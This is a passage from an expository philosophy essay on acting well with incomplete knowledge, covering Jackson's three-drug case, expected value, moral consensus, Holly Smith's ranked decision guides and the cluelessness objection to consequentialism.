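# Acting Well on Incomplete Knowledge, and What Moral Consensus Can Add

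## What does it mean to act well on a partial picture of the world?

A *world-model* is an agent's representation of the world and of what would follow from each of her options. Nobody has a complete one. Parents, doctors, juries and governments all act on world-models that leave things out and get things wrong. The theory of moral choice under uncertainty is the part of ethics concerned with when an incomplete world-model is good enough to act on, and what "good enough" could mean. Related work on *moral consensus* concerns what wide agreement on a moral judgement can add when people's own knowledge is not enough.

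Much of ethics sets aside uncertainty about what an act will cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with trolley cases, in which one person will certainly die if the agent turns the trolley and five certainly will if he doesn't. Principles that seem firm in these cases become hard to apply when the outcomes are uncertain. For example, if killing an innocent person is always wrong, it is unclear whether an act that carries a minuscule risk of killing one is also wrong.

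### Gaps in a world-model

A woman is cooking dinner for friends. She wonders what one new guest can eat but has no evidence about it, which is *ignorance*. She thinks the soup stock is vegetarian when it contains fish, which is a *false belief*. She has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, an example that *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) takes from the decision theorist Leonard Savage. She faces *uncertainty* about the sixth egg because she can list the possibilities and has some grounds for weighing them, but doesn't know which is true. The dessert contains rum, and it has never occurred to her that a guest may have given up alcohol, which is *unawareness*. She gives that possibility no probability, high or low, because she doesn't have it in mind.

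The cook can notice her own ignorance and uncertainty, so she can call the new guest or break the sixth egg into a saucer first. With false belief and unawareness, nothing prompts her to check. Being wrong about the stock, for example, feels exactly like being right about it. This is one reason why choosing well despite missed possibilities is a separate problem from choosing well under known odds.

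Uncertainty also varies in severity. Bradley and Drechsler compare someone about to toss a coin of unknown bias with someone who has tossed it a thousand times and concluded that it is fair. The second person can confidently put the chance of heads at one half, while the first may reasonably decline to settle on any figure. On their scale, ignorance is the extreme at which the agent has no relevant information, and unawareness is the most severe form of uncertainty about what is possible.

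Some philosophers use "ignorance" much more broadly. Rik Peels defines it as the absence of true belief, which makes false belief one variety, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ignorance* lists six varieties in all. Three of them concern matters the person has never considered, and they differ in depth. In the shallowest, advice to think harder helps, because the person would see the problem as soon as someone mentioned it, as the cook would with the rum. In the next, she would need new evidence even after the thought occurred to her. In the deepest, the advice doesn't help because she lacks the concepts to have the thought, like a surgeon who went from one patient to the next with unwashed hands before anyone had a germ theory of disease.

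All of these gaps can concern morality as well as fact. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* gives an example of each. Someone may hesitate to give pills to a friend with a headache because she doesn't know whether they are painkillers or rat poison. Someone else may know exactly what would happen if she had an abortion or didn't, and still be unsure whether having one is permissible. More facts about consequences would settle the first case but not the second. The cook may be unsure both about the egg and about whether it is wrong to serve lamb. Uncertainty about which moral principles are correct is called *moral uncertainty*.

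The cook could treat the moral status of the lamb as one more unknown fact, like the state of the egg, and put a probability on it. That may be the right approach. But Bradley and Drechsler argue that one can convert one kind of uncertainty into another only by making it more severe. This case shows why, because the cook has a fair idea how often eggs are rotten but nothing comparable to go on for the moral status of sheep. Hedden is more sceptical still, and tentatively suggests that no important sense of "ought" depends on a person's uncertainty about basic moral truths. The next distinctions hold the moral standards fixed and vary only what the agent knows about the facts.

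### The doctor and the three drugs

Most of the literature works from a case in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991). Jill, a doctor, must decide how to treat her patient John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

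"Should" could mean at least three things here. In the *objective* sense, what Jill should do depends on all the facts, so she should prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. In the *evidence-relative* sense, it depends on her evidence, so she should prescribe A. In the *belief-relative* sense, it depends on what she actually believes. In Jackson's story, Jill has read the literature carefully and her beliefs match her evidence, so she should again prescribe A.

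A small change to the story makes all three differ. Suppose C is the cure, the published evidence is evenly balanced, and Jill has misremembered a study and is quite sure that B is the cure. Then she objectively ought to prescribe C, her evidence supports A, and her beliefs support B.

(Terminology in this field is a mess. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, calls an act "subjectively right" when it is what the agent ought to do given what she has *reason* to believe, which is the evidence-relative sense. Other writers keep "subjective" for what she does believe.)

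Why A, exactly? The usual answer runs through *expected value*, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here *a* is an option, *o* ranges over its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the option, and V(o) is the outcome's value. The figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry are 100 for a complete cure, 90 for a partial cure and −100 for John's death, with B and C equally likely to be the cure. For simplicity drug A is certain to bring the partial cure. Then:

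- Drug A: 1 × 90 = 90
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Drug C: the same sum, 0

So drug A is by far the better choice. Now suppose Jill learns something that favours B, and write *p* for her probability that B is the cure. The expected value of B becomes 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which exceeds drug A's 90 only when p is above 0.95. At 80 per cent confidence, B's expected value is still only 60. The same 95 per cent threshold applies to the other risky drug.

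The threshold is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it, and −100 is strangely mild for a death when clearing up a rash scores +100. If death is valued at −10,000, Jill needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure. If death stays at −100 but the safe drug's partial cure is worth only 50, 75 per cent is enough. How sure she needs to be before acting depends on what is at stake on each side, so no single level of confidence suits every decision.

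Philosophers usually conclude from the case that the right choice can be an option the agent *knows* is not the best. Jill is certain that one of B and C would do more for John than A, but she should still prescribe A. It also follows that "do whatever is most likely to be best" is a bad rule. If Jill is 60 per cent confident that B is the best drug, following the rule would mean prescribing B, even though its expected value is 20 and A's is 90.

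Parfit makes the same point with a case in which every choice puts lives at risk. Ten miners are trapped together by rising floodwater, and they are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second gate does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The first two gates each have an expected value of five lives, while the third saves nine for certain. Yet whoever closes the third gate knows that one of the other two would have saved all ten.

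Fred Feldman and Peter Graham reject this lesson. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, reports that Feldman discusses a case just like Jill's and insists that the right act is still to give the drug that would in fact be best. Graham imagines a man who has promised to switch on a light at six o'clock. It is six, but all the man's evidence indicates that it isn't, and a friend who knows the time tells him he is obliged to switch on the light. Graham argues that the friend seems to be telling the truth, and if so, the man was already obliged, whatever his evidence. Mason replies that this begs the question, because the friend's remark is shorthand for how the evidence looks from the friend's position. If a well-informed colleague told Jill "prescribe B!", she would ask what the colleague knew, rather than call the statement false or simply obey it.

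The dispute is real, but it is mostly about which of the three senses should count as moral rightness. As Mason notes, almost all commentators agree about which drug Jill should prescribe. Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, sorts the philosophers involved into "Debaters", who think there is one "ought" and argue over what it depends on, and "Dividers", who accept several and study how they are related. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, contains an argument against keeping a single "ought" and asking what someone ought to do *given only* her evidence, or *given only* her beliefs. For example, knowing only that someone made a promise doesn't settle whether she ought to keep it. That also depends on whether she promised freely and whether a more urgent duty has come up, and there is always another such fact.

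Parfit's argument seems hard to reject for someone who has to decide what to do. She cannot aim at the truth rather than at what she has reason to believe, because she cannot tell the two apart when she decides. This leaves open whether a moral theory must be usable by people who know little.

### Three standards for a good enough picture

If "ought" has several senses, there are several things a world-model might be good enough for. It might be good enough to find the option with the best outcome, to make a reasonable choice (one that fits the evidence and the stakes), or to make a blameless choice (one for which nobody could fairly fault the agent).

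People switch between these standards all the time without saying so. Sepielli's example is the 2000 draft of American football players, in which teams chose 198 others, including six quarterbacks, before anyone took Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest quarterbacks ever. Judged by the outcome, the San Francisco 49ers should have picked Brady over Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game for them, but Carmazzi was a sensible pick given what anyone could have known that day. Mason illustrates the third standard with an officer who has a warped idea of duty after years in the army and orders a court martial, sincerely believing that duty requires it. People may say that he did right by his conscience and still think he made a bad decision.

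Jill's picture of the world completely fails the first standard, since it lacks the one fact that determines which drug is best. It fully meets the second, because she knows that one of the two drugs is lethal and that she can't tell which. A partial picture can be enough to act on if the person knows what is missing from it. In the version where Jill misremembers the study, her picture is fuller but worse, because a false belief fills the gap.

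The second standard needs a limit on how much rationality it requires. Mason sets the limit at what a *reasonable* agent would believe and do, meaning someone who is rational enough, and good enough at estimating probabilities and recognizing which values are relevant. Perfect rationality would be too demanding, and it would be an odd benchmark because perfectly rational agents would never get into many of the situations in which real people have to choose.

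Blame is harder to assign, because it doesn't depend on outcomes or, in any simple way, on the agent's beliefs. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, a man snatches a baby's sweet for his own amusement and throws it in the dirt, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. He saves the child's life but deserves no credit for it. People can also be at fault for what they believe. Parfit ties blame to the evidence-relative sense and holds that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act. Peels is more lenient. On his account, as the Notre Dame review describes it, blameless ignorance is at least some excuse, even when it is ignorance that one had the obligation at all. Ignorance is culpable only when it comes from *knowingly* neglecting one's duties as an inquirer. Parfit's view therefore leaves the Jill with the faulty memory open to blame, while on Peels's she may well have an excuse,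 provided that she never knowingly neglected her reading. The reviewer remarks that this sets a very high bar for blame, which seems right, and people who worry about prejudice and motivated ignorance will probably find it too high.

### What a moral consensus is, and what it might do

So far Jill has been deciding alone. Real doctors have colleagues, professional codes and ethics committees, and when they can't settle a question themselves they often look to what others agree on. A *moral consensus* is wide agreement on a moral judgement, but the phrase means little until someone specifies who agrees and under what conditions they reached agreement.

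An *actual* consensus is one that some population holds. A survey can find it, but it can be badly wrong. Plato, for example, regarded the jury's verdict on Socrates as a shared opinion and a terrible one. An *expert* consensus is agreement among people with special training or an assigned role. Moreno, in *Consensus, Role and Authority of*, describes how bioethics grew up around expert consensus, beginning in the early 1960s, when dialysis machines could extend life indefinitely but were too scarce to treat everyone who needed them. Moreno also points out that the idea of a moral expert is ambiguous. Experts can report what people have valued, which is a kind of social science. They can also say what people *ought* to value, but then their standing depends on their arguments.

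An overlapping consensus, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, is agreement on a judgement among people with different moral starting points. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a Catholic may all conclude that doctors must not experiment on patients without consent, each for a different reason. Moreno calls this kind of agreement superficial, but not as a criticism. Committees often agree about a case while their members differ over general principles, and trying to settle the principles too can destroy that agreement. An overlapping consensus differs from a compromise, in which the parties arrive with fixed positions and give up the parts they care about less.

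Lastly, an *idealised* consensus is the agreement people would reach if they reasoned well and knew the relevant facts, so polls can't measure it. Philosophers mostly study it indirectly, by considering which disagreements would remain under those conditions. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, defines a fundamental moral disagreement as one that would persist among people who are at least rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the non-moral facts. Philosophers dispute whether any such disagreements exist.

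A consensus of any of these kinds might play three different roles. In its *evidential* role, it indicates what is right but doesn't make it right. Similarly, "prescribe B!" from the colleague in Jill's office was worth listening to because of what the colleague might know.

Agreement plays a *constitutive* role when it is all or part of what makes something right. Law and manners work this way. According to Open Education Alberta's *Meta-Ethics*, drunk driving is illegal because a legislature made it so, and spitting in public is rude because of an unspoken convention. On a conventionalist view of ethics, moral truths are of the same type, and a society's agreement supplies its *moral frame*, the standards relative to which acts are right or wrong. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds a related but more demanding view. Moellendorf (2000), in *Consensus and Cognitivism in Habermas's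 Discourse Ethics*, reads him as holding that a moral norm is valid only if people actually reach consensus on it in real discussion.

In its *coordinating* role, a consensus lets people act together, whether or not it reflects any truth about what is right. In one of Parfit's examples, two rescuers who cannot communicate must each pick one of three courses of action. If both pick the first, they save nine people. If both pick the second, or both pick the third, they save ten. If they pick differently, they save no one. Two sensible rescuers will both pick the first, because it is the only one that stands out, and save nine. Had they agreed on the second beforehand, they would have saved ten, even though the second was no better than the third.

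## Must a moral theory be usable by people who know little?

A soldier knows that he must not kill innocent civilians. He sees a suspicious car and can't tell whether the driver is a civilian or a terrorist about to set off a bomb. He has no doubts about the rule, but he can't apply it without knowing who the driver is. The case comes from the philosopher Holly Smith, whose book *Making Morality Work* (2018) is about what moral theories can offer people who lack information.

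Smith distinguishes two jobs that people expect a moral theory to do. Its theoretical job is to explain what makes acts right or wrong, and its practical job is to give people a standard they can use to choose. The rule against killing innocent civilians may do the theoretical job well, since it explains why shooting the driver would be wrong if he is a civilian. But this soldier can't use the rule to choose, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts against it.

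### Criterion and decision procedure

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, gave an early reason to think that a moral theory need not be usable by people who know little, and repeated it in a 1973 Polish version. Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would have better consequences. Critics had complained that nobody could live by it. They argued that a bystander who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of doing something else has in effect chosen to let him drown. They also argued that, because calculating is itself an act, a consistent utilitarian would have to calculate whether to calculate, then whether to do that calculation, and so on without end.

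Bales thought these complaints were not objections to act utilitarianism itself. He borrows an example from Richard Brandt, in which a Frenchman in wartime England is deciding whether to heat his room to 70°F rather than 50°F, despite a government request to save fuel. On act utilitarianism, he may turn up the heating if and only if that would do at least as much good as anything else he could do. The Frenchman might reply that he wanted a *decision procedure*, a method of working out what to do from the information he has. The theory is a *criterion of rightness*, an account of the feature that makes right acts right. Someone can accept the criterion without deciding by calculation, and she might do more good by keeping her promises and helping people in trouble. If calculating is slow, self-defeating or endless, that is a reason not to calculate, but the criterion could still be true.

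Bales seems right about this. But the Frenchman still doesn't know what to do about his heating, and the soldier doesn't know what to do about the car. In *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* (2012), Smith points out that non-utilitarian moral rules have the same problem. A rule against convicting innocent people, for example, is little use to a judge who can't tell whether the defendant is guilty.

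### Being wrong and being unsure

It is surprisingly hard to say what using a theory involves. As Bales noticed, anyone can derive the instruction "perform the act that would maximize utility" from act utilitarianism, but that instruction isn't helpful.

Smith's definition rules out this trick. A person can use a principle to make a decision only if there is an act that she believes she could perform, knows how to go about, and believes has the feature the principle requires. Those beliefs must also be enough to lead her to a prescription for that act if she wanted guidance from the principle. Sally and Molly, for example, both accept that they should carry out their job responsibilities. Sally believes that hers include opening the safe, so she can use the principle. Molly can't use it, because she has no idea what her responsibilities are. She can tell herself to carry them out, but she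 doesn't believe of any movement she could make that it would count as doing so.

A person with false beliefs can still use a moral principle in one sense. Suppose John's principle is to give his wife a card on their wedding anniversary. He believes the anniversary is today and decides to give her a card, but it's next week. In the terms of Smith's book, John can use his principle in the *core* sense, because he gets from the principle to a decision, but not in the *extended* sense, which also requires true beliefs.

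Smith treats error and uncertainty as separate problems. In *Subjective Rightness* (2010), Smith imagines two security guards, each in a skyscraper that a plane has just hit, whose moral codes require them to save the people inside. Tom is wrongly sure that the lifts will fail, so he sends everyone down the stairs. Pete is unsure. He thinks the stairs offer a 50 per cent chance of getting people out and the lifts only 20 per cent, so he also chooses the stairs. In both cases the building collapses before anyone gets out, although the lifts would have kept working long enough to save them.

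Tom's code guided him, although to the wrong act, but Smith argues that Pete's code gave him no guidance, because it requires him to save people and doesn't address his *chances* of saving them. According to Smith, readers who think Pete's code obviously favours the better chance have switched to a different principle, about what is best given one's uncertainty, and are so used to making the switch that they don't notice it.

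### Three responses

Smith considers three ways of responding to these problems. The *austere* response is to leave the theory alone and hold that if people can't apply it, the defect is in them. The *pragmatic* response is to treat usability as a test of a theory's correctness and replace any theory that fails. A utilitarian might then redefine right acts as those with the best *expected* consequences, so that Pete's choice is right and there is no further sense in which it was wrong. The *hybrid* response keeps the theory's criterion of rightness and adds a second tier of *decision guides*, rules that people can apply with the information they have.

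The choice depends partly on why anyone would want a usable theory. In a review of *Making Morality Work*, Graham (2019) lists four reasons that Smith considers. Guiding choice may be part of the concept of morality. It may be unfair if only well-informed people can live successful moral lives. A theory that people can't use will do little for social welfare, and it won't lead them to act in the pattern it counts as best.

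Smith accepts the austere response to the problem of error. She thinks the pragmatic response fails because no plausible theory can guarantee that everyone who tries to follow it will succeed. Even if theorists settle for the most usable theory they can get, it is hard to know which one that is. Decision guides don't help either, because people can't tell which guides would best make up for their mistakes, and some, like Tom, don't know they have made any.

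The austere response also gives up less than it seems to. Tom can still make a decision that accords with his values. Simon Rosenqvist explains in another review of the book that Smith regards this as a degree of autonomy. If the theory excuses ignorance, Tom can also live a blameless life. The austere response doesn't secure the gains in welfare or the best pattern of action, but on Smith's account no other response can either.

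Smith thinks the austere response gives up too much when the problem is uncertainty. Pete has no settled belief that the stairs would save people, and the soldier has none about whether the driver is innocent, so neither can use his code even in the core sense. Replacing the code with a single more modest rule, such as "maximize expected value", isn't enough because, as Smith (2022) observes in *Moral Decision Guides*, relatively few people can estimate which act would do that. She therefore adopts the hybrid response, with many guides rather than one.

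Rosenqvist suggests that usability might affect how good a theory is without affecting whether it is true, a possibility Smith leaves out. Newton's law of gravitation is false, but it is a good theory to some extent because it is useful and important. This is an attractive way to grade theories, but it doesn't help the soldier decide about the car.

### How ranked guides select an act

Each moral theory has its own ranking of guides. The theory's criterion is first, and a rule to maximize *expected deontic value* is second. Expected deontic value is expected value measured in how right or wrong an act might turn out to be. Cruder rules rank lower, and the lowest permits every option. A person should follow the highest-ranked guide she can use, and in simple cases the act it recommends is what Smith calls *subjectively right* for her.

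Smith's example is Katya, a mayor who must cut spending in the least damaging way and is choosing between the education budget and the public transport budget. Smith doesn't claim to have the full ranking, so the order and figures here are only an illustration. Suppose Katya thinks that cutting transport would certainly do 20 units of damage. Cutting education, she thinks, has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of doing 50. Its expected damage is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 units, so she should cut transport. With more or less information, she would use a different guide:

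| What Katya believes | Highest guide she can use | What to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting education would certainly do less damage | Make the least damaging cut | Education |
| The probabilities and amounts just given | Minimize expected damage | Transport |
| Cutting education would probably do less damage, but she has no idea of the amounts | Do what is most likely to be least damaging | Education |
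| Only that her predecessor cut transport in similar circumstances | Do what your predecessor did | Transport |
| Nothing relevant | Any option is permissible | Either |

The recommendation changes as Katya knows less, even if the city's situation stays the same. "Do what is most likely to be least damaging" is a version of the rule that failed in the case of Jill and the three drugs. But Katya falls back on it only when she can't estimate the stakes, and then it seems better than nothing.

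The bottom guide, which permits everything, is less satisfying. It helps meet Smith's requirement that there be a usable rule for every decision, but if the soldier had to fall back on it, he would learn only that he may shoot or not shoot.

To apply her moral theory, Katya must also follow a guide because she believes it is appropriate to that theory. In Smith's story, her predecessor won re-election after cutting transport, so Katya might instead copy that choice because it would be good for her career.

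### Are the guides necessary, and are they moral?

Graham prefers the austere response for uncertainty as well as error. He objects that Smith's definition of usability demands too much certainty. Suppose he knows only that pressing a button has a 50 per cent chance of producing more utility than doing nothing, and a 50 per cent chance of making no difference. Graham thinks he can surely use act utilitarianism to decide to press it. In the book, Smith says her definition implies that people who are less than certain often can't use standard moral principles. She calls this implication "perhaps startling" but correct.

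Graham's example seems to show that the definition is too strict. But the criterion alone is enough in that example because pressing the button can't turn out worse than doing nothing. Pete's choice to take the stairs could turn out worse than taking the lifts, and shooting the driver could turn out far worse than holding fire. In cases like these, people need a way to weigh one risk against another, which the criterion doesn't provide.

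Graham thinks that people should weigh such risks, but he holds that the principles for doing so belong to rationality, not morality, because they concern how to pursue whatever goals one has. The devil could use the same "ought" when choosing a plague over an earthquake because the plague would cause more suffering. Smith replies that Jill morally ought to choose the safe drug whether or not she wants to act morally. Graham later revised his view and tied the "ought" to the goals that Jill *ideally* should have. Smith answers that there are many ideals, including financial and athletic ones, and that people have a moral ideal in mind when they judge Jill. Smith's position seems stronger, although the dispute doesn't affect which drug Jill should prescribe.

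### Guides for choosing guides

A more serious difficulty is that Katya may not know how to rank the guides. If she is unsure whether minimizing expected damage ranks above copying her predecessor, "use the highest-ranked guide" does not help her. Smith's solution is to add *precepts* for ranking the guides, *maxims* for ranking the precepts, *counsels* for ranking the maxims, and so on without end. Katya gets guidance at the first level where she is no longer uncertain.

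Smith concedes that for some people the uncertainty may never run out. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, quotes her admission that she has found no way to rule out such cases. She takes comfort in thinking that they affect only a tiny minority of "deeper thinkers". Graham doubts this, because he suspects that uncertainty *grows* as the questions become more abstract. That is plausible for anyone who actually asks the questions, since most people have firmer views about school budgets than about how to rank maxims.

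Most people never consider the regress. An essay on it in The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes conscious doubt, which a person feels while deliberating, from the doubt she has about anything she wouldn't bet her life on. A guitarist may have the second kind of doubt about the names of the strings and still play a chord without thinking. People need rules only for conscious doubt, so in practice the regress stops when they no longer feel it.

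This explains how people manage to act, but it doesn't show that they act well. In the essay's example, a doctor is unsure whether a child should take a certain medicine. She would be reckless to prescribe it despite her doubts, and no less reckless if a swig of coffee made them go away. The case for higher-level rules is therefore modest. Someone who has compared the rules can give some weight to each one that might be right, even if she takes a leap of faith in the end, while someone who acts on the first rule that comes to mind gives no weight to its rivals. The same defence works for Smith's hierarchy, which can't guarantee guidance to everyone but can still improve many people's decisions.

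### Knowing what one ought to do and still not deciding

Clarke-Doane argues that no theory is usable by everyone, even among people who know all the moral facts. Someone might know that she ought to kill one person to save five, and also know that by a very similar standard, "ought-twin", she should not kill the one. She could still wonder which standard to act on. More moral knowledge won't settle this, because by each standard she should act on that standard. Clarke-Doane concludes that what to do is not a question of fact, and that people settle it by forming an intention rather than a belief. If so, the search for a universally usable theory is misconceived. But people who are uncertain at every one of Smith's levels can still decide what to do, so, contrary to what Smith thought, they need not lose their autonomy.

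Smith gives a sort of reply in a brief note in her book, where she remarks that nothing in her argument seems to depend on whether deliberation ends in a belief. Given her definition of usability, that looks right. The definition concerns what a person could work out *if she wanted* guidance from a theory, whereas Clarke-Doane's deliberator is wondering whether to take the theory's guidance at all. The soldier has already resolved not to kill a civilian, and he would still be stuck if Clarke-Doane were right about everything. Clarke-Doane's argument makes the regress less alarming, but only by showing that people can decide without guidance.

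### Building people's limits into what they ought to do

Hicks's *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain* defends a *non-ideal* theory, in which an agent's imperfections help determine what she ought to do. The theory rests on the principle that someone morally ought to do something only if she *agentially can*. Roughly, she must be able to form the intention to do it by responding to reasons in the way she is currently disposed to. A sudden change of belief or character that isn't a response to reasons doesn't count. She ought to do whichever act promotes the most moral value among those she agentially can perform.

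Hicks applies this to Ayo, a physician who has enough of a drug to cure either two patients who need small doses or one who needs a large dose because of a disability. Ayo knows the medical facts but is unsure whether it would be worse to help fewer people or to turn someone away because of a disability. Ayo is very conscientious and averse to moral risk, and could consult the hospital's ethicist and follow the advice. Hicks argues that someone with this character can't simply choose whom to treat when a safer option is available, so Ayo ought to consult the ethicist, even if one of the other options would be better.

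Limits of this kind don't excuse people forever. Someone whose grudge prevents her from making amends with an enemy today should take steps, such as therapy, that will let her do it later. In the short run, though, the theory can be very undemanding. If the best a would-be torturer of animals can manage is to take a nap, then that is what he ought to do. Hicks accepts this as a drawback of the theory.

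Hicks's theory has a more awkward consequence for people who care too little. In Hicks's version of the drug case, the risky drug would cure the patient, but a careful doctor can't bring herself to gamble with it, so she ought to give the safe one. A reckless doctor with the same patient and the same evidence can gamble, and because the gamble would happen to succeed, Hicks's theory seems to imply that he ought to. Hicks accepts that the theory can require people to do what they consider wrong or risky if they care relatively little about doing right as such. But it is hard to see why a doctor's carelessness should change which drug he ought to give.

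Hicks also grants that the theory doesn't reliably guide action, because people rarely know which of their options would promote the most value. Hicks replies that an accurate account of what someone ought to do is rarely helpful advice. A beginner at baseball, for example, learns more from "keep your eye on the ball" than from a complete description of how to move. That is a fair point, but "keep your eye on the ball" is the kind of rule that Smith puts in her second tier. Hicks's theory has room for such rules, and anyone trying to live by it would probably need them.

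## Do unpredictable consequences leave us without guidance?

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) argues that people know even less about which option is best than Hicks concedes. Most of an act's effects lie in the distant future, where nobody can foresee them, and together they may outweigh the foreseeable ones. *Cluelessness* means having no justified view about which option has the better total consequences. Lenman uses it to attack *consequentialism*, the family of theories, including act utilitarianism, on which consequences alone determine whether an act is right.

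Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a story from the priest Max Tremmel. Tremmel's predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, Johann Kühberger, said he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys. If the story is true, an obviously good act had catastrophic results that nobody could have predicted at the time.

Much smaller acts also change history. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road, an example from Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016). This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is then born, affects thousands of others over a lifetime, and may have descendants for as long as there are people.

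In *The Cluelessness Objection*, Chappell (2023) reconstructs Lenman's argument as having three premises: people have no idea what the long-term effects of their actions will be; if consequentialism is true, those effects determine what people ought to do; and an adequate moral theory must be able to guide action. Together, these imply that consequentialism isn't adequate.

Anyone who accepts Bales's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure will doubt the last premise. But MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out a version of the argument that doesn't need it. The Holocaust had an enormous effect on which people would later exist, so nobody can know its total consequences. If rightness depended on total consequences, nobody could know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Everybody knows he did, so rightness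 must depend on something else.

### Do distant effects fade or cancel out?

One reply is that distant effects are too small to matter. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart compared them to the furthest ripples on a pond, and G. E. Moore had tentatively suggested something similar in 1903. Greaves points out that an act's effects on who exists don't shrink in this way. If helping an old lady cross the road changes which child is born, much of what that child does over a lifetime, and another child would not have done, matters more than whether she had help. The number of people whose existence depends on the act also grows with each generation.

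Greaves thinks the good and bad effects will partly cancel out, but not nearly enough. The relevant mathematics is the theory of *random walks*. If someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin, stepping forward on heads and back on tails, many of her steps will undo earlier ones, but her typical distance from the starting point will still grow with the square root of the number of steps.

To see what this means for the old lady, suppose that helping her has a foreseen benefit of 10 units. Suppose it also has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each of which is equally likely to make the outcome 1 unit better or 1 unit worse than not helping, independently of the others. Then:

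- The standard deviation of the net unforeseen effect is √10,000 = 100.
- Its average size, ignoring whether it is good or bad, is √(2/π) × 100, or about 80.
- Helping is better in fact if the net unforeseen effect is above −10. The chance of that is about Φ(10/100) = 0.54, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Nearly all of the 10,000 effects cancel, but the remainder is typically eight times the foreseen benefit. So the act that looks better turns out better only about 54 per cent of the time. With a million effects, the typical remainder is about 800 and the 54 per cent falls to 50.4 per cent. Real effects aren't independent, but if they tend to go the same way, the remainder would be even larger. Greaves concludes that nobody can justifiably be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better total consequences than another.

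### Expected value and the principle of indifference

This sounds devastating, but the *expected* advantage of helping is still 10. Each unforeseen effect contributes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so all of them together contribute nothing:

10 + 10,000 × 0 = 10

Jill likewise knew which drug to prescribe without knowing which would be best. In the evidence-relative sense of "ought", someone can have a good reason to help the old lady while having almost no idea whether helping her will make the world better.

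The calculation depends on giving each unforeseen effect an equal chance of being good or bad. The usual justification is the *principle of indifference*: if someone has no more reason to believe one possibility than another, she should give them equal probability. Lenman objects that the principle is false, and many philosophers of probability agree, because it yields different probabilities depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

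Greaves illustrates this *partition problem* with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. We know only that its cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of one half. If they are ten separate colours, it gives red one tenth. Listing every colour doesn't solve the problem, because it isn't obvious whether turquoise counts as a separate colour. The same problem arises with measurements. If we don't know the size of a cube, spreading probability evenly over its possible side lengths doesn't spread it evenly over its possible volumes.

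Greaves replies that the partition problem refutes only an unrestricted principle. If a stranger is about to toss a coin and we know nothing else about it, one half is surely the right probability for heads. Medical statistics often start from a similar assumption about what to believe before the evidence comes in, so someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting her doctor about a test result. The old lady's case resembles the coin toss because, for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exactly parallel and equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does.

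Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted principle. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less hopeful about justifying it, but argues that no kind of practical rationality would be possible without it. That seems enough at least in the old lady's case, because it would be bizarre to give more weight to the possibility that helping her leads to a dictator than to the possibility that not helping her does.

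Lenman has another objection, which doesn't depend on probabilities. Cowen retells the case behind it in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). A commander must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One is probably far better than the other, and the future of civilization may depend on the choice, but the commander has no military reason to favour either. Landing at beach A would break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog provides at best an extremely weak reason to choose beach B, because its suffering is tiny compared with what is at stake.

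Chappell answers that the strength of a reason depends on the absolute value at stake, which doesn't shrink when something bigger is also at stake. A broken leg is just as painful during an invasion. If the commander has nothing else to go on, sparing the dog seems right.

Cowen suggests that Lenman's example draws on a different intuition, the *Principle of Roughness*. When two options differ in complicated ways and seem roughly equal, a small improvement to one need not make it the better option. Someone who can't rank Beethoven above Mozart won't change her mind on hearing that Beethoven wrote one more pleasant two-minute piano piece. A real commander would probably be in this position, with reports about tides, cliffs and gun positions, some favouring each beach, and no agreed way to weigh them. Concern for the dog would then be much less likely to decide his choice.

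### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves calls the old lady's case *simple cluelessness*, because the evidence about unforeseen effects is symmetrical. In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one option would tend to be substantially better, different reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

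Greaves's main example is donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Mogensen cites estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell that a net costs around $4.50 to buy and distribute, and that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Such estimates count the benefit to the children but leave out the effects on everyone else when more children survive, which could easily matter more in total.

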